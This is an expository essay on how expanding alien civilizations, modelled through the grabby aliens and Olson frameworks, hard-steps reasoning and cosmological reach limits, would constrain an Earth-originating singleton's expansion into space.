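# How expanding alien civilizations would limit an Earth-originating singleton

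## What a singleton is and why it might control expansion into space

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. One argument for having one is that humanity's descendants may eventually settle other stars and galaxies, and that this expansion could be wasteful or dangerous if nobody controls it. A singleton could in principle bind its own colonists, but it would have no authority over a civilization that began on another planet and is also expanding. Whether it could still decide how space gets used depends partly on physics, which is fairly well understood. It also depends on how common such civilizations are and on what happens when two of them meet, and estimates of both differ enormously.

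### Bostrom's definition and the singleton hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that the highest-level agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A democratic world republic would meet this definition, as would a world dictatorship. So would a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could thwart its plans. Bostrom points out that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaving people alone. A singleton also doesn't need a central body. Suppose there is a moral code under which followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people accept the code and can check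 on one another, joining benefits even those who don't care about it, so it may spread to everyone. The code is then a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every party would prefer to avoid but can't safely quit on its own.

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely true than not. He points to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also argues that technology could help one agency take or keep control, for example through better surveillance or a decisive lead in artificial intelligence, though he concedes that cryptography may make such control harder. The historical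 trend is weak evidence for anything beyond Earth, since it happened on one planet where a message took months at most. Bostrom also concedes that concentrating authority is risky in itself, because if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too, with no better-run neighbour to overtake it or take in its emigrants.

The hypothesis is about Earth-originating life only, and it does not require an otherwise empty universe. Bostrom writes that many singletons could exist if they were far enough apart to be out of causal contact. He also writes that a government of Earth is not a singleton if aliens, or space colonies outside its control, are close enough to reach it. These conditions are awkward to apply to two civilizations that start a few billion light-years apart and make contact only after a very long time. On a strict reading, Earth's singleton might stop being one on the day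 the frontiers met. It is simpler to use the word for a single highest authority over all Earth-originating life, and to ask separately what lies outside it. A singleton in this sense can still end up with only part of the space it could have reached.

### Three reasons for controlling expansion

The first difficulty in governing settlers after they leave is distance. A signal to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes one way, according to an essay in The Space Review, so even there ordinary conversation is impossible. A signal to the nearest star takes over four years, and one to the Andromeda galaxy about 2.5 million. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay from the research institute Forethought, cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies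 might need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response, and each would have reason to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. *Space races*, Anders Sandberg's 2018 technical report on fast settlement, concludes that good ground rules have to be in place before the settlements lose contact, because nobody can add them afterwards.

Another problem Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve is a colonization race that would burn up the "cosmic commons", the unclaimed matter and energy in space. He relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which competing colonizers use more and more of what they find to reach the next place first. How much they would waste is disputed. Sandberg calculates that the resources needed for near-maximal speed are very small compared with the volume of space that the speed opens up, although he still expects serious losses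 if rivals fight or are pushed into using resources early.

The third reason is that a single colony might do irreversible harm. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists possible causes, including self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Stone argues that the risk accumulates across star systems. If each of *N* systems has an independent chance *p* of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a hundred million systems, each with a chance of one in a hundred million, that is about 63 per cent.

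The arithmetic is sound, but the argument needs *p* to be above zero, and nobody knows whether physics allows vacuum decay. Stone puts the probability that it is a real possibility at 50 per cent. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about 25 per cent that anyone could trigger it deliberately, even with the most advanced technology. These are personal judgements. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, more colonies add no risk of this kind. The argument is stronger for another harm that Forethought describes, in which a colony creates suffering on an astronomical scale and its neighbours cannot stop it. That requires cruelty or error and a great deal of computing power, but no exotic physics.

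All three reasons favour fixing the rules before the first settlers leave, or sending the means of enforcement along with them.

### How far an expanding civilization can reach

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that expansion on this scale would take relatively few resources for a civilization that had mastered its own solar system. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. Nature already contains self-copying machines, and an acorn of about one gram can build an oak. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore model a 30-gram replicator, a device that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds industry from local material and makes copies of itself. A spacecraft carrying one is called a self-replicating or von Neumann probe.

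Energy for the launch would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels on the planet would power the first mining, and the mined material would become collectors that power more mining. Because each round of mining would power a larger one, the whole planet would be dismantled in about 31 years, according to the paper's calculation. Fixed launchers would then fire the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for braking. The probes would fly directly to their target galaxies instead of stopping at stars along the way, since a longer trip through empty space adds mainly time. In the version with fusion rockets, each probe has a mass of 15 tonnes and leaves at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and two go to every galaxy within range, about 1.5 billion probes in all. Launching them would take six hours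 of the swarm's energy output, hence the paper's title. On arrival, the replicators would build new swarms and send a second wave of probes to the stars of their galaxy.

Nobody has built a replicator of this kind, and Armstrong and Sandberg say that their claim to be conservative is weakest for the braking rockets, especially the fission ones. They also calculate the energy needed for a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980. This increases the six hours to 11,400 years, which is still negligible on a cosmic scale. The conclusion therefore holds without extreme miniaturization, but it requires that replication work at all and that machines survive millions or billions of years in transit. If both conditions are met, energy does not limit an expanding civilization, whether it comes from Earth or elsewhere.

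The speed of light and the expansion of the universe together limit how far a singleton could expand. The space between distant galaxies is stretching, so a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast, and the stretching is accelerating. Gravity holds individual galaxies and clusters together, but the gaps between clusters keep growing. Cosmologists usually divide out the stretching and give distances as they are today, called comoving distances. In these terms, a beam of light that leaves Earth now covers less distance each year and approaches a fixed limit that it never passes. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines this limit, the event horizon, as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie beyond it. Telescopes pick up light that left these galaxies long ago, but no ship or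 signal sent today will ever reach them.

The reachable universe is the matter that a civilization leaving now could reach. For a civilization travelling at the speed of light, Sandberg puts its radius at about 4.71 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light-years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives 16.5 billion light-years. The two figures differ by about 7 per cent, probably because the calculations use different cosmological measurements. Ord estimates that roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, less than 5 per cent of those now observable, and that about three more move out of reach every year.

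Real ships would be slower. Cosmic expansion also reduces the momentum of anything that coasts, so a probe launched at half the speed of light passes each successive galaxy more slowly than the last. If it stops now and then to build up speed again, it gets almost twice as far. The distances below come from Sandberg and from Armstrong and Sandberg; the last column follows from cubing the ratio of the radii.

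| Speed of travel | Farthest reach (billion parsecs) | Billion light-years | Share of the volume reachable at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed, one launch | 1.24 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 50% of light speed, constant re-acceleration | 2.36 | 7.7 | 13% |
| 80% of light speed, one launch | 2.33 | 7.6 | 12% |
| 99% of light speed, one launch | 4.09 | 13.3 | 65% |
| Light speed | 4.71 | 15.4 | 100% |

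A civilization limited to half the speed of light that keeps re-accelerating can reach about as far as one that launches once at 80 per cent of light speed. Reach over these distances depends on the frontier speed, the average rate at which the edge of the settled region advances, including stops. If the frontier speed is steady, the reachable radius is proportional to it and the amount of reachable matter is proportional to its cube. At a tenth of light speed, a civilization could reach only about a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed.

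Ord identifies a smaller boundary within the reachable universe, at half its radius, or about 8 billion light-years. A traveller who goes beyond it, even at light speed, can never return, and no message sent from there can reach home. Seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies past this boundary. For ships that travel at half the speed of light and report back by radio, the limit is a third of the radius, or 5.5 billion light-years. A singleton that spread across the whole reachable universe could therefore never be run by a central government that receives reports from all its settlements and answers them. The settlers would have to carry with them whatever held it together, in the form of a shared code or identical machines. In about 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will be permanently cut off from one another.

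These figures all assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. This is the standard model, and it fits present measurements, but Ord warns that the question is not settled. If the acceleration does not continue, these boundaries may not apply.

### Existence, danger and what to do about it

An expanding civilization of independent origin counts as a rival here if it would claim space that Earth's singleton could otherwise reach. It need not be hostile or begin inside the reachable universe. Ord shows that a civilization starting today could affect something within humanity's reach from up to about 33 billion light-years away, twice the radius of the reachable universe. A sphere with the larger radius has eight times the volume of the reachable universe, and a civilization that started earlier could come from even farther away.

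Whether a singleton has rivals is an empirical question. The best-known attempt to answer it is the grabby aliens model of Hanson and co-authors, a statistical model of when visibly expanding civilizations appear. Whether rivals would be dangerous depends on weapons, defences and motives, but even a peaceful rival would have taken the galaxies it reached first. If rivals do exist and are dangerous, that still doesn't settle whether a singleton should act any differently.

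The mere possibility of rivals can change how a civilization should expand. Sandberg finds that a colonizer trying to get in ahead of other civilizations should concentrate on one range of distances if their density is known, and spread its effort over many distances, out to the edge of the reachable universe, if it is uncertain. Other threats from rivals would not change the plan. Stone heads one part of his essay "If aliens exist, there is no long-term future", arguing that independent civilizations would sooner or later trigger something like vacuum decay, by malice or by accident, and that a bubble of it may already be on its way. He then assumes for the rest of the essay that humanity is alone. This is reasonable because a bubble moving at the speed of light would arrive without warning and, on his account, there is no defence against it, so a singleton that feared one would have nothing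 to do differently.

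## The grabby aliens model and when expanding civilizations would meet

Nobody has observed a civilization beyond Earth, so any estimate of when a singleton would meet a rival must rely on indirect evidence. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use the date at which humans appeared, the timing of a few events in Earth's history, and the absence of any visibly altered region in the sky. They conclude that civilizations expanding at more than half the speed of light already control a large part of the universe, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly a billion years.

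### Hard steps

A lifeless planet must go through many changes before it has a civilization, and some of them may be hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the origin of complex life may both be hard steps. Almost every planet stops being habitable before it completes all the hard steps. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this model in 1983, and Hanson and colleagues start from it.

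If a step has an expected waiting time *a*, the chance that it happens within a much shorter time *t* is about *t*/*a*. The chance that two steps both happen within *t* and in the required order is about *t*²/(2*a*₁*a*₂), with the 2 because only half of all possible pairs of dates come in the right order. For *n* steps, the chance is *t*^*n* divided by a constant that depends on the waiting times. These times are unknown but don't change as the planet ages, so with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2^6, or 64, times the chance of producing a civilization. One that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance, provided the steps are still hard over the longer period.

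The same mathematics describes cancer, where researchers have tested it. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and the average wait for each one in a given cell is far longer than a human life. But the body has about 30 trillion cells, so one of them often acquires all the mutations, and the timing of cancers follows the power law. This is good evidence for the formula, but it doesn't show how many hard steps life on Earth had to pass.

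Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the spacing of events in Earth's history. On the few planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps occur at roughly even intervals, even if some are much harder than others. This is because they must all fall within the same limited period, and their dates are spread like random points across it. With *n* steps, there are *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, including the gap between the last step and the end of the period.

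Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. That remaining time implies about four hard steps. Life seems to have appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies twelve or thirteen steps. Hanson and colleagues use a power of six as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. This rough estimate comes from two intervals on one planet, and uncertainty about when life first appeared would by itself allow anything from about 6 to 26 steps.

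### Why humans look early

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, which is young compared with how long most of its stars will last. Around 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times longer, and only about 8 per cent of interstellar gas has turned into stars so far. If small, long-lived stars have habitable planets, the power law greatly favours those planets, and most civilizations should appear in the very distant future.

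Hanson and colleagues calculate how early humans appeared relative to other civilizations. For each date, they count the stars that have formed and still have habitable planets, weighting each star by the hard steps its planets could have completed by then. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 per cent of all civilizations appear by today, for almost any choice of the other inputs. With six hard steps, the share is below 10.6 per cent even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, about the lifetime of the Sun. With three hard steps, it is below 10 per cent if the limit is 15 billion years.

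One could remove the puzzle by supposing that small stars rarely have habitable planets. Planets that orbit small stars at a habitable distance tend to keep one side permanently turned to the star, and they may also suffer from flares and lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems matter only if advanced life has to develop much as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered by ocean, for example, and most of these problems would affect them little. In their calculation, the puzzle also goes away only if small stars are almost completely excluded, not if they are just much less favourable than large ones.

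The grabby aliens model explains humanity's apparently early arrival by a deadline. If expanding civilizations fill the universe within a few billion years and prevent new ones from arising in the space they hold, no later civilization will be able to evolve on a long-lived planet and find an empty universe around it, as humans have. Humanity's arrival date should then be compared only with those of other civilizations that arose before the deadline, and among these it is unremarkable. This explanation works for any kind of life and any path of evolution, but it assumes that humanity's arrival is early enough to need explaining. If small stars are in fact barren, the date is much weaker evidence that anyone else is expanding.

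### The model and its three parameters

Hanson and colleagues define a grabby civilization as one that expands in every direction at a constant speed and visibly changes the space it holds. No new grabby civilization can begin inside that space, and the civilization lasts until another one displaces it. Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens after two grabby civilizations meet. The two civilizations might fight or keep a peaceful border.

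Only a tiny share of civilizations would have to expand this way, because those few would end up with most of the space. Hanson and colleagues argue that species and cultures on Earth have tended to spread into new territory whenever they could, and that when one group stops, others usually continue. They also argue that coordination over such large distances would be hard. But a singleton could stop everyone in its civilization from expanding, so this part of the argument is weaker for civilizations that form one before they leave home.

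The model has three parameters. One is the power *n*, which describes how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilization rises with time and is estimated from events in Earth's history. Hanson and colleagues apply this power law to galaxy-sized regions, where planets form and die at different times, and find it a crude but usable approximation in most cases.

Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate the birth rate, which is the number of grabby civilizations that appear in a given volume. They assume that humanity has some chance of giving rise to a grabby civilization within about ten million years, and that the present is a typical date for one to begin. The estimate doesn't require humanity to expand. They compare it to judging a planet's gravity by how high one could jump there, which works even if one never jumps.

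The third parameter is the frontier speed, which the model assumes is the same for every civilization. The physicist S. Jay Olson, who made the same assumption in earlier models, argues in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) that the resources needed to go faster must rise steeply at some point below the speed of light. Mature civilizations that want as many resources as possible should therefore all expand at close to the same practical limit.

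Hanson and colleagues simulated these assumptions by scattering up to 100 million possible origins at random through a box of space, giving each a date drawn from the power law, and removing every origin that lay inside an earlier civilization's region. The remaining origins form a pattern in space and time. Halving the speed halves the distances between civilizations but leaves the pattern otherwise unchanged, while changing the birth rate stretches or shrinks it. To assign real dates, they assumed that humanity is equally likely to have any position in the order of arrival.

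### Why an empty sky suggests fast expansion

In the simulations, grabby civilizations already hold a third to a half of the universe by the typical date when a new one begins. From Earth, their regions would usually look much larger than the full Moon, and telescopes should easily find them if the civilizations change them in obvious ways. We most likely see none because their frontiers move at almost the speed of light, so the light that would reveal them reaches us only shortly before they do.

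Suppose a civilization starts expanding from a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe for simplicity. Its light reaches Earth after a billion years. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, it arrives after two billion years, so people on Earth could see it coming for a billion years. At 90 per cent of light speed, the frontier arrives only about 110 million years after the first light. For most of the time since it started, the civilization would be either invisible from Earth or already here, and if it were already here, humans would not have evolved to look for it. If expansion is fast, most observers would therefore see an empty sky, even while civilizations are filling the universe.

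In simulations by Hanson and colleagues, an empty sky is very unlikely if grabby civilizations expand at less than about a third of the speed of light, especially when the power *n* is high. They conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. In their results, with a power of six and a frontier at half the speed of light, more than three-quarters of new civilizations can already see another one when they begin, so an even faster frontier fits our empty sky better. The spacecraft that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would be fast enough, though frequent stops could make the frontier slower than the ships.

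This reasoning depends on the changes being visible. Hanson and colleagues consider the case where altered regions differ so subtly from natural ones that astronomers haven't noticed them. If people would still have noticed living inside one, the rest of the model applies, but the sky's appearance is no longer evidence of how fast the civilizations expand. Astronomers could then look for faint circular borders between regions. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that if machines expand without giving off much waste energy, the model limits how densely such civilizations can occur but provides little information about whether anyone could see them. A rival of that kind would still take galaxies that a singleton wanted.

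### How many there are and when they would meet

On the website Grabby Aliens (2021), the team summarizes its results as about one grabby civilization per million galaxies and a meeting in roughly a billion years. In the paper, each civilization eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and the meeting is about 200 million to 2 billion years away. According to the abstract, grabby civilizations hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe today. The simulations give a slightly wider range, a third to a half, for the average date of origin.

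Hanson and colleagues report detailed results for two combinations of speed and power. The ranges below cover the middle half of the simulated civilizations.

| | Half of light speed, *n* = 6 | Three-quarters of light speed, *n* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of origin (billion years after the Big Bang) | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Share of space that others hold at that date | 17% to 68% | 19% to 71% |
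| Time from origin to first meeting (billion years) | 0.5 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

The share of space already taken when a civilization arises varies widely, because the earliest begin in an almost empty universe and the latest begin in the last gaps. Meeting times also vary, and in the first combination one civilization in a hundred meets a neighbour within about 19 million years. With a higher power, civilizations arise closer together in time, so each has less time to grow before it reaches its neighbours. The model is least reliable if humanity is among the first to arise, because the power law then fits poorly, and in that case Earth's descendants would also have the most room and the longest wait before meeting anyone.

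Hanson and colleagues count as a galaxy any group of stars with more than a million times the mass of the Sun, so "one per million galaxies" makes these civilizations sound rarer than they would be. Most of these galaxies are very small, and the Milky Way has about a thousand times as many stars as the average one, so one origin per million galaxies is about one per thousand galaxies like ours. At the density of galaxies they use, a million galaxies occupy a cube roughly 800 million light-years on a side.

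If the model is right, rivals would limit a singleton far more than the expansion of the universe would. Even a civilization at the top of the range, with 30 million galaxies, would have well under 1 per cent of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable, though he may define a galaxy differently.

The meeting times apply if Earth's descendants set out soon, so that their frontier and the alien frontier approach each other. If Earth's descendants stayed at home, the alien frontier would have to cross the whole distance, and the wait would be at least twice as long.

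### Quiet civilizations and humanity's own chances

Most civilizations may never become grabby, since they might die out, lack the means or decide against it. A quiet civilization is one that does not expand far or visibly change large volumes of space, and humanity is currently quiet. Hanson and colleagues write *R* for the number of quiet civilizations per grabby one. If grabby civilizations develop out of quiet ones, the average quiet civilization has a 1/*R* chance of becoming grabby.

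The model does not determine *R*, but it connects humanity's prospects with the search for signals from other civilizations. Grabby civilizations are very rare, so quiet ones can only be common near Earth if *R* is huge. For a power of six, *R* must exceed 10,000 for even one other quiet civilization to be expected to have ever existed in the Milky Way. For one to be expected to be active there now, *R* must exceed 10 million if quiet civilizations last a million years on average, or 100 million if they last only 100,000 years.

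Someone who expects to find neighbours in the Milky Way should therefore think that the average civilization at humanity's stage has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever becoming grabby. Most people seem more hopeful. In one author's Twitter poll about humanity's prospects, the median answer corresponded to an *R* of about 2.5, or a 40 per cent chance. With an *R* that low, the chance that the Milky Way has ever had another quiet civilization would be no more than about 1 in 4,000.

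Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, divide the question in the same way. They multiply the rate at which civilizations like humanity appear by the fraction *q* that go on to expand, so *q* corresponds to 1/*R*. Neither number separates civilizations that can't expand from those that choose not to. A low *q* would be alarming if extinction were the usual reason, but much less so if many civilizations formed singletons that chose not to expand. Both numbers are also averages over all such civilizations, and a singleton that has survived and mastered space travel has already passed many of the points at which others fail.

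### Olson's models of a filling universe

Olson began publishing such models several years before Hanson and colleagues, who describe theirs as a modest variation on his. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), he treats expanding civilizations like bubbles of steam in boiling water. The civilizations start at random places, grow as spheres and eventually fill everything. He calls a region saturated once a civilization has reached it and put its matter to use.

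The fraction of space that remains unsaturated at time *t* is

*g*(*t*) = exp(−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′).

Here *f*(*t*′) is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear at an earlier time *t*′, and *V*(*t*′, *t*) is the volume that a civilization appearing at *t*′ fills by time *t*. The integral runs from the Big Bang to time *t* and gives the average number of spheres that would cover a randomly chosen point. If the average is one, about 37 per cent of points happen to lie outside every sphere, and the other 63 per cent of space is saturated. If it is two, about 86 per cent is saturated.

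In Olson's basic example, one new civilization appears per billion years in a cube of space about 4.6 billion light-years on a side, and its frontier moves at half the speed of light. The universe would already be about 88 per cent saturated, and observers nearly everywhere would have been able to see this for more than a billion years, which doesn't match what we see from Earth. In another example, the frontier moves at 94 per cent of light speed, and 800 million years pass between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change. The universe is then 98.8 per cent saturated, but an observer in the remaining space has only a 2.5 per cent chance of being able to see any of it. The long delay matters because space expands between the probes' arrival and the visible changes. The changes spread through the same galaxies as the probes did, but those galaxies are farther apart by then, so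 the edge of the visibly altered region can advance faster than light although no object or signal does. Olson describes the settings needed for this as rather extreme.

A long delay isn't necessary for saturation to stay hidden. In his 2018 paper, Olson leaves it out and derives a simple formula for the chance of seeing at least one expanding civilization. Light from a given date has spread through a larger volume than a frontier that set out on the same date. If the frontier moves at a fraction *v* of light speed, the volume is larger by a factor of 1/*v*³. So if an average of *m* frontiers would have reached a random point by now, the light of *m*/*v*³ civilizations would have reached it. An observer whose galaxy is still untouched can expect to see the difference, *m*(1/*v*³ − 1). Written in terms of the saturated fraction *h*, the chance of seeing at least one is

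1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/*v*³ − 1).

The table applies this formula to three saturated fractions.

| Frontier speed | 10% saturated | 40% saturated | 63% saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 52% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 75% of light speed | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% of light speed | 4% | 17% | 31% |
| 99% of light speed | 0.3% | 2% | 3% |

The formula needs no assumption about how often life arises or how the universe expands. It shows that an empty sky is very weak evidence of how much of the universe civilizations occupy, unless one also knows the frontier speed. With frontiers moving at 90 per cent of light speed, most observers would see no expanding civilizations even if such civilizations had taken 63 per cent of space.

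Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) uses humanity's date of arrival to estimate how common expanding civilizations are. It assumes that humans are not extreme latecomers among civilizations that arise in untouched galaxies. If expanding civilizations were too common, they would have taken nearly every galaxy long ago, and humans would be implausibly late. The paper's 81 scenarios combine nine expansion speeds, three assumptions about how late humans are and three about how often cosmic explosions sterilize planets. A typical result is one new expanding civilization per billion years among perhaps a hundred million large galaxies. In every scenario where the frontier moves at 90 per cent of light speed, the expected number of expanding civilizations visible from Earth is below one.

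When such a civilization is visible, it should in principle be hard to overlook. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson calculates that the nearest one would typically cover around 1 per cent of the whole sky, roughly the area of 2,000 full Moons. But it would probably be about a billion light-years away. The largest search he discusses found nothing, but it covered about 100,000 relatively nearby galaxies and was not designed to detect anything at such distances.

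### Where the two approaches agree

Both models assume that civilizations arise at random and expand steadily at a common speed, and both use the date of humanity's appearance to set how often they arise. Olson's formula gives a 97 per cent chance of seeing another civilization if the universe is 40 per cent full and frontiers move at half the speed of light. This fits the finding of Hanson and colleagues that most new civilizations in such a universe would see another. In both models, a large part of space could already be occupied without astronomers on Earth seeing any sign of it. The nearest rival would probably be hundreds of millions of light-years away or more, so no survey of nearby galaxies could rule one out.

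Olson's typical rate produces one civilization per billion years in a sphere about 5 billion light-years in radius, which has roughly a thousand times the volume that Hanson and colleagues give each civilization. This is partly because the power law puts most origins late and close together, so many small regions fill space instead of a few large ones. The difference could determine whether a singleton's neighbours leave it millions of galaxies or many billions.

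They also use humanity's date for different purposes. Olson's model has no hard-steps power law and assumes in its standard version that civilizations arise on planets like Earth between 4.5 and 6 billion years after the planets form. Without any expanding civilizations, the average date of arrival is then 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion. Humans are only slightly early, which needs no explanation, and their date shows only that expanding civilizations can't be too common. The rate at which such civilizations appear could be many orders of magnitude below this upper limit. Olson finds that the chance that it is within a factor of ten of the limit depends heavily on how one expresses ignorance about the rate. For a frontier moving at half the speed of light, one way of doing so gives a chance of about 0.1 per cent and another gives between 3 and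 10 per cent. Someone who accepts Olson's model but not the hard-steps calculation can therefore set a maximum for the number of rivals but no minimum.

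## How strong the evidence is that such civilizations exist

Hanson and colleagues infer that rivals exist from humanity's early arrival, and humans look early mainly because of the hard-steps formula. Carter inferred that some hard steps must exist from a coincidence in timing, without having observed any. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. If intelligent life usually evolves much faster than that, humans should have appeared when Earth was far younger, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, a biological process would happen to match the pace of an astronomical one, which he also found implausible. He concluded that intelligent life usually needs far longer than a star's lifetime, so it almost never appears, and when it does, it tends to appear late.

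### Whether evolution had to pass any hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that humans evolved late because the conditions they needed arose late. Early Earth had almost no oxygen in its atmosphere. Photosynthesis had permanently raised the level above a trace by about 2.2 billion years ago, but oxygen settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present amount, so Earth has suited them for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Industry needs even more, because open fires don't keep burning below about 88 per cent. On their account, each earlier transition may have been likely once its own conditions existed.

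Supporters of the hard-steps model usually look for transitions that seem to have happened only once, since a likely event should have happened repeatedly. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues suggest that some of these events may look unique only because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. For example, algae and plants can photosynthesize because an ancestor absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a unique event until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing independently about 100 million years ago. They know of only three such species. If the same thing had happened in the remote past and the species had died out, probably nobody would ever find out.

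A transition may also have happened only once because the first group to make it prevented others from following, either by taking all the available resources or by changing the environment. For example, the oxygen that living things released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it. The five candidate steps are about 840 million years apart on average and fairly evenly spaced, as the model predicts. The oxygen explanation also leaves a version of Carter's coincidence in place. Oxygen took about 4.2 billion years to reach a level that suits humans, and Earth will probably lose its complex life in another billion years or so, so a geological process has nearly the same timescale as the Sun. Mills and colleagues reply that other planets may gain oxygen faster,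 in which case Earth was slow. But if the rise of oxygen depends on chance and usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable, it was itself a hard step.

Astronomers may eventually be able to test this with telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of distant planets. Most Earth-like planets that are old enough should have plenty of oxygen if Mills and colleagues are right, but hardly any should if oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step.

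### What remains of the earliness puzzle

Whether there were any hard steps matters more to the puzzle than whether there were three or twelve. If there was only one hard step, it is equally likely to happen at any time while a planet is habitable. On planets that stay habitable for a trillion years, only about 1 per cent of civilizations would then arise in the first 10 billion years. Humans therefore still look early if small stars have many such planets.

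If there are no hard steps, nearly every suitable planet would produce a civilization after a delay set by its geology. If that delay is typically a few billion years, civilizations would appear at about the rate at which stars formed a few billion years earlier, which is close to what Olson assumes. We could then explain the date humanity appeared without a deadline, and that date would no longer be evidence that rivals exist.

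The absence of hard steps would also make civilizations at humanity's stage common. If every large galaxy produces one such civilization per billion years, at most about one in a hundred million could go on to expand, because Olson's estimates typically allow only one new expanding civilization per billion years among a hundred million large galaxies. Someone who accepts the alternative of Mills and colleagues therefore has to believe either that the later stages are very difficult or that almost all civilizations stay at home.

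### What humanity's existence and date imply

Any argument based on when humanity appeared also depends on a rule for how observers should reason about their own place in the universe. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), Olson describes the two most popular rules. The self-sampling assumption treats humanity as a random draw from a "reference class" of similar life, so it favours theories on which humanity is typical of the civilizations that exist, however many there are. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which a civilization like humanity was more likely to exist, which usually means theories with more such civilizations.

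Three imaginary universes of equal size that seem equally probable at first illustrate the difference. In one, no civilization expands, so new ones keep arising for as long as there are habitable planets. In the other two, expanding civilizations soon take all the space. The evidence is that humanity has arisen by today's date, and the reference class contains every civilization that arises independently.

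| | Civilizations that arise by today | Civilizations that ever arise | Probability with self-sampling | Probability with self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expands | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
| Space fills up, few civilizations | 10 | 20 | 49.5% | 8% |
| Space fills up, many civilizations | 100 | 200 | 49.5% | 83% |

Under self-sampling, the evidence depends on the share of civilizations that arise by today. That share is 1 per cent in the first universe and 50 per cent in the other two, so humanity's having arisen by now strongly favours a universe that is filling up. The grabby aliens model relies on this reasoning. But this reasoning can't distinguish the second universe from the third, although a singleton would have far more rivals in the third.

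Under self-indication, the relevant quantity is the number of civilizations that arise by today, which is the same in the first two universes. An early date is fifty times rarer in the first, but the first also has fifty times as many civilizations. Humanity's early arrival is therefore not evidence of a deadline for someone who accepts self-indication. That person should still expect rivals, because humanity is more likely to exist in a universe where civilizations arise often.

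The empty sky limits how far this can go. Let *m* again be the average number of alien frontiers that would have reached a random point by now, and *v* their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. If a fixed fraction of civilizations expand, self-indication gives each value of *m* a weight proportional to *m*. The chance that a galaxy is still untouched is e^(−*m*), and by Olson's formula the chance that an observer there sees no expanding civilization is e^(−*m*(1/*v*³ − 1)). Multiplying the three gives

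*m* e^(−*m*/*v*³).

If every order of magnitude of *m* is given equal prior weight, the most probable value is *m* = *v*³. At that value, civilizations have already taken about 52 per cent of space if they expand at 90 per cent of light speed, or 12 per cent if they expand at half the speed of light. The chance that *m* is less than a hundredth of its most probable value is about 1 per cent. Self-indication and an empty sky together therefore imply that rivals almost certainly exist and are about as common as they could be without being easy to see.

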